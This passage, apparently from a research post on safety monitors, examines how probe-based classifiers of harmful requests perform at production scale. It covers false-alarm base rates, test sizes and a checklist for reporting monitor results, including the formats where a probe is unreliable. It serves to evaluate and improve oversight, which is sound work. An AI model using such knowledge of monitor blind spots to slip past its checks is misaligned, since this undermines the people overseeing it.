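Even in plain chat, where the probe is nearly perfect, a 1% false-positive rate means about 100 false alarms for every harmful request it catches. That may be acceptable for sending requests to another classifier, but not for blocking users.

Cunningham and colleagues' full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 5,000 flags a day at this volume. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, at least four-fifths of those flags would be false alarms, even if the system caught every harmful request. The probe would send 550,000 requests a day to the second classifier at its 5.5% escalation rate.

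Small tests can't establish rates this low. By the rule of three, showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 benign prompts, none of which the probe flags.

### What a report on a monitor should state

- What a flag does (blocks the request, sends it to another classifier or only records it), and whether the monitor reads the request, the response or both.
- The training data and formats, the layer, the tokens the probe reads and how it combines their scores.
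- Which test formats were absent from training, from threshold setting and from the choice of probe.
- AUROC in each format, with the result of a text-only baseline.
- The threshold and how the developers set it, with detection and false-positive rates in each format and their confidence intervals.
- The source of the benign prompts, with separate results for ordinary traffic and for requests that resemble harmful ones.
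- The detection rate among harmful requests that the model answered, and the number of such requests.
- The expected number of false alarms per day, with the assumed traffic and share of harmful requests.
- The formats in which nobody should rely on the probe, and what covers them instead.
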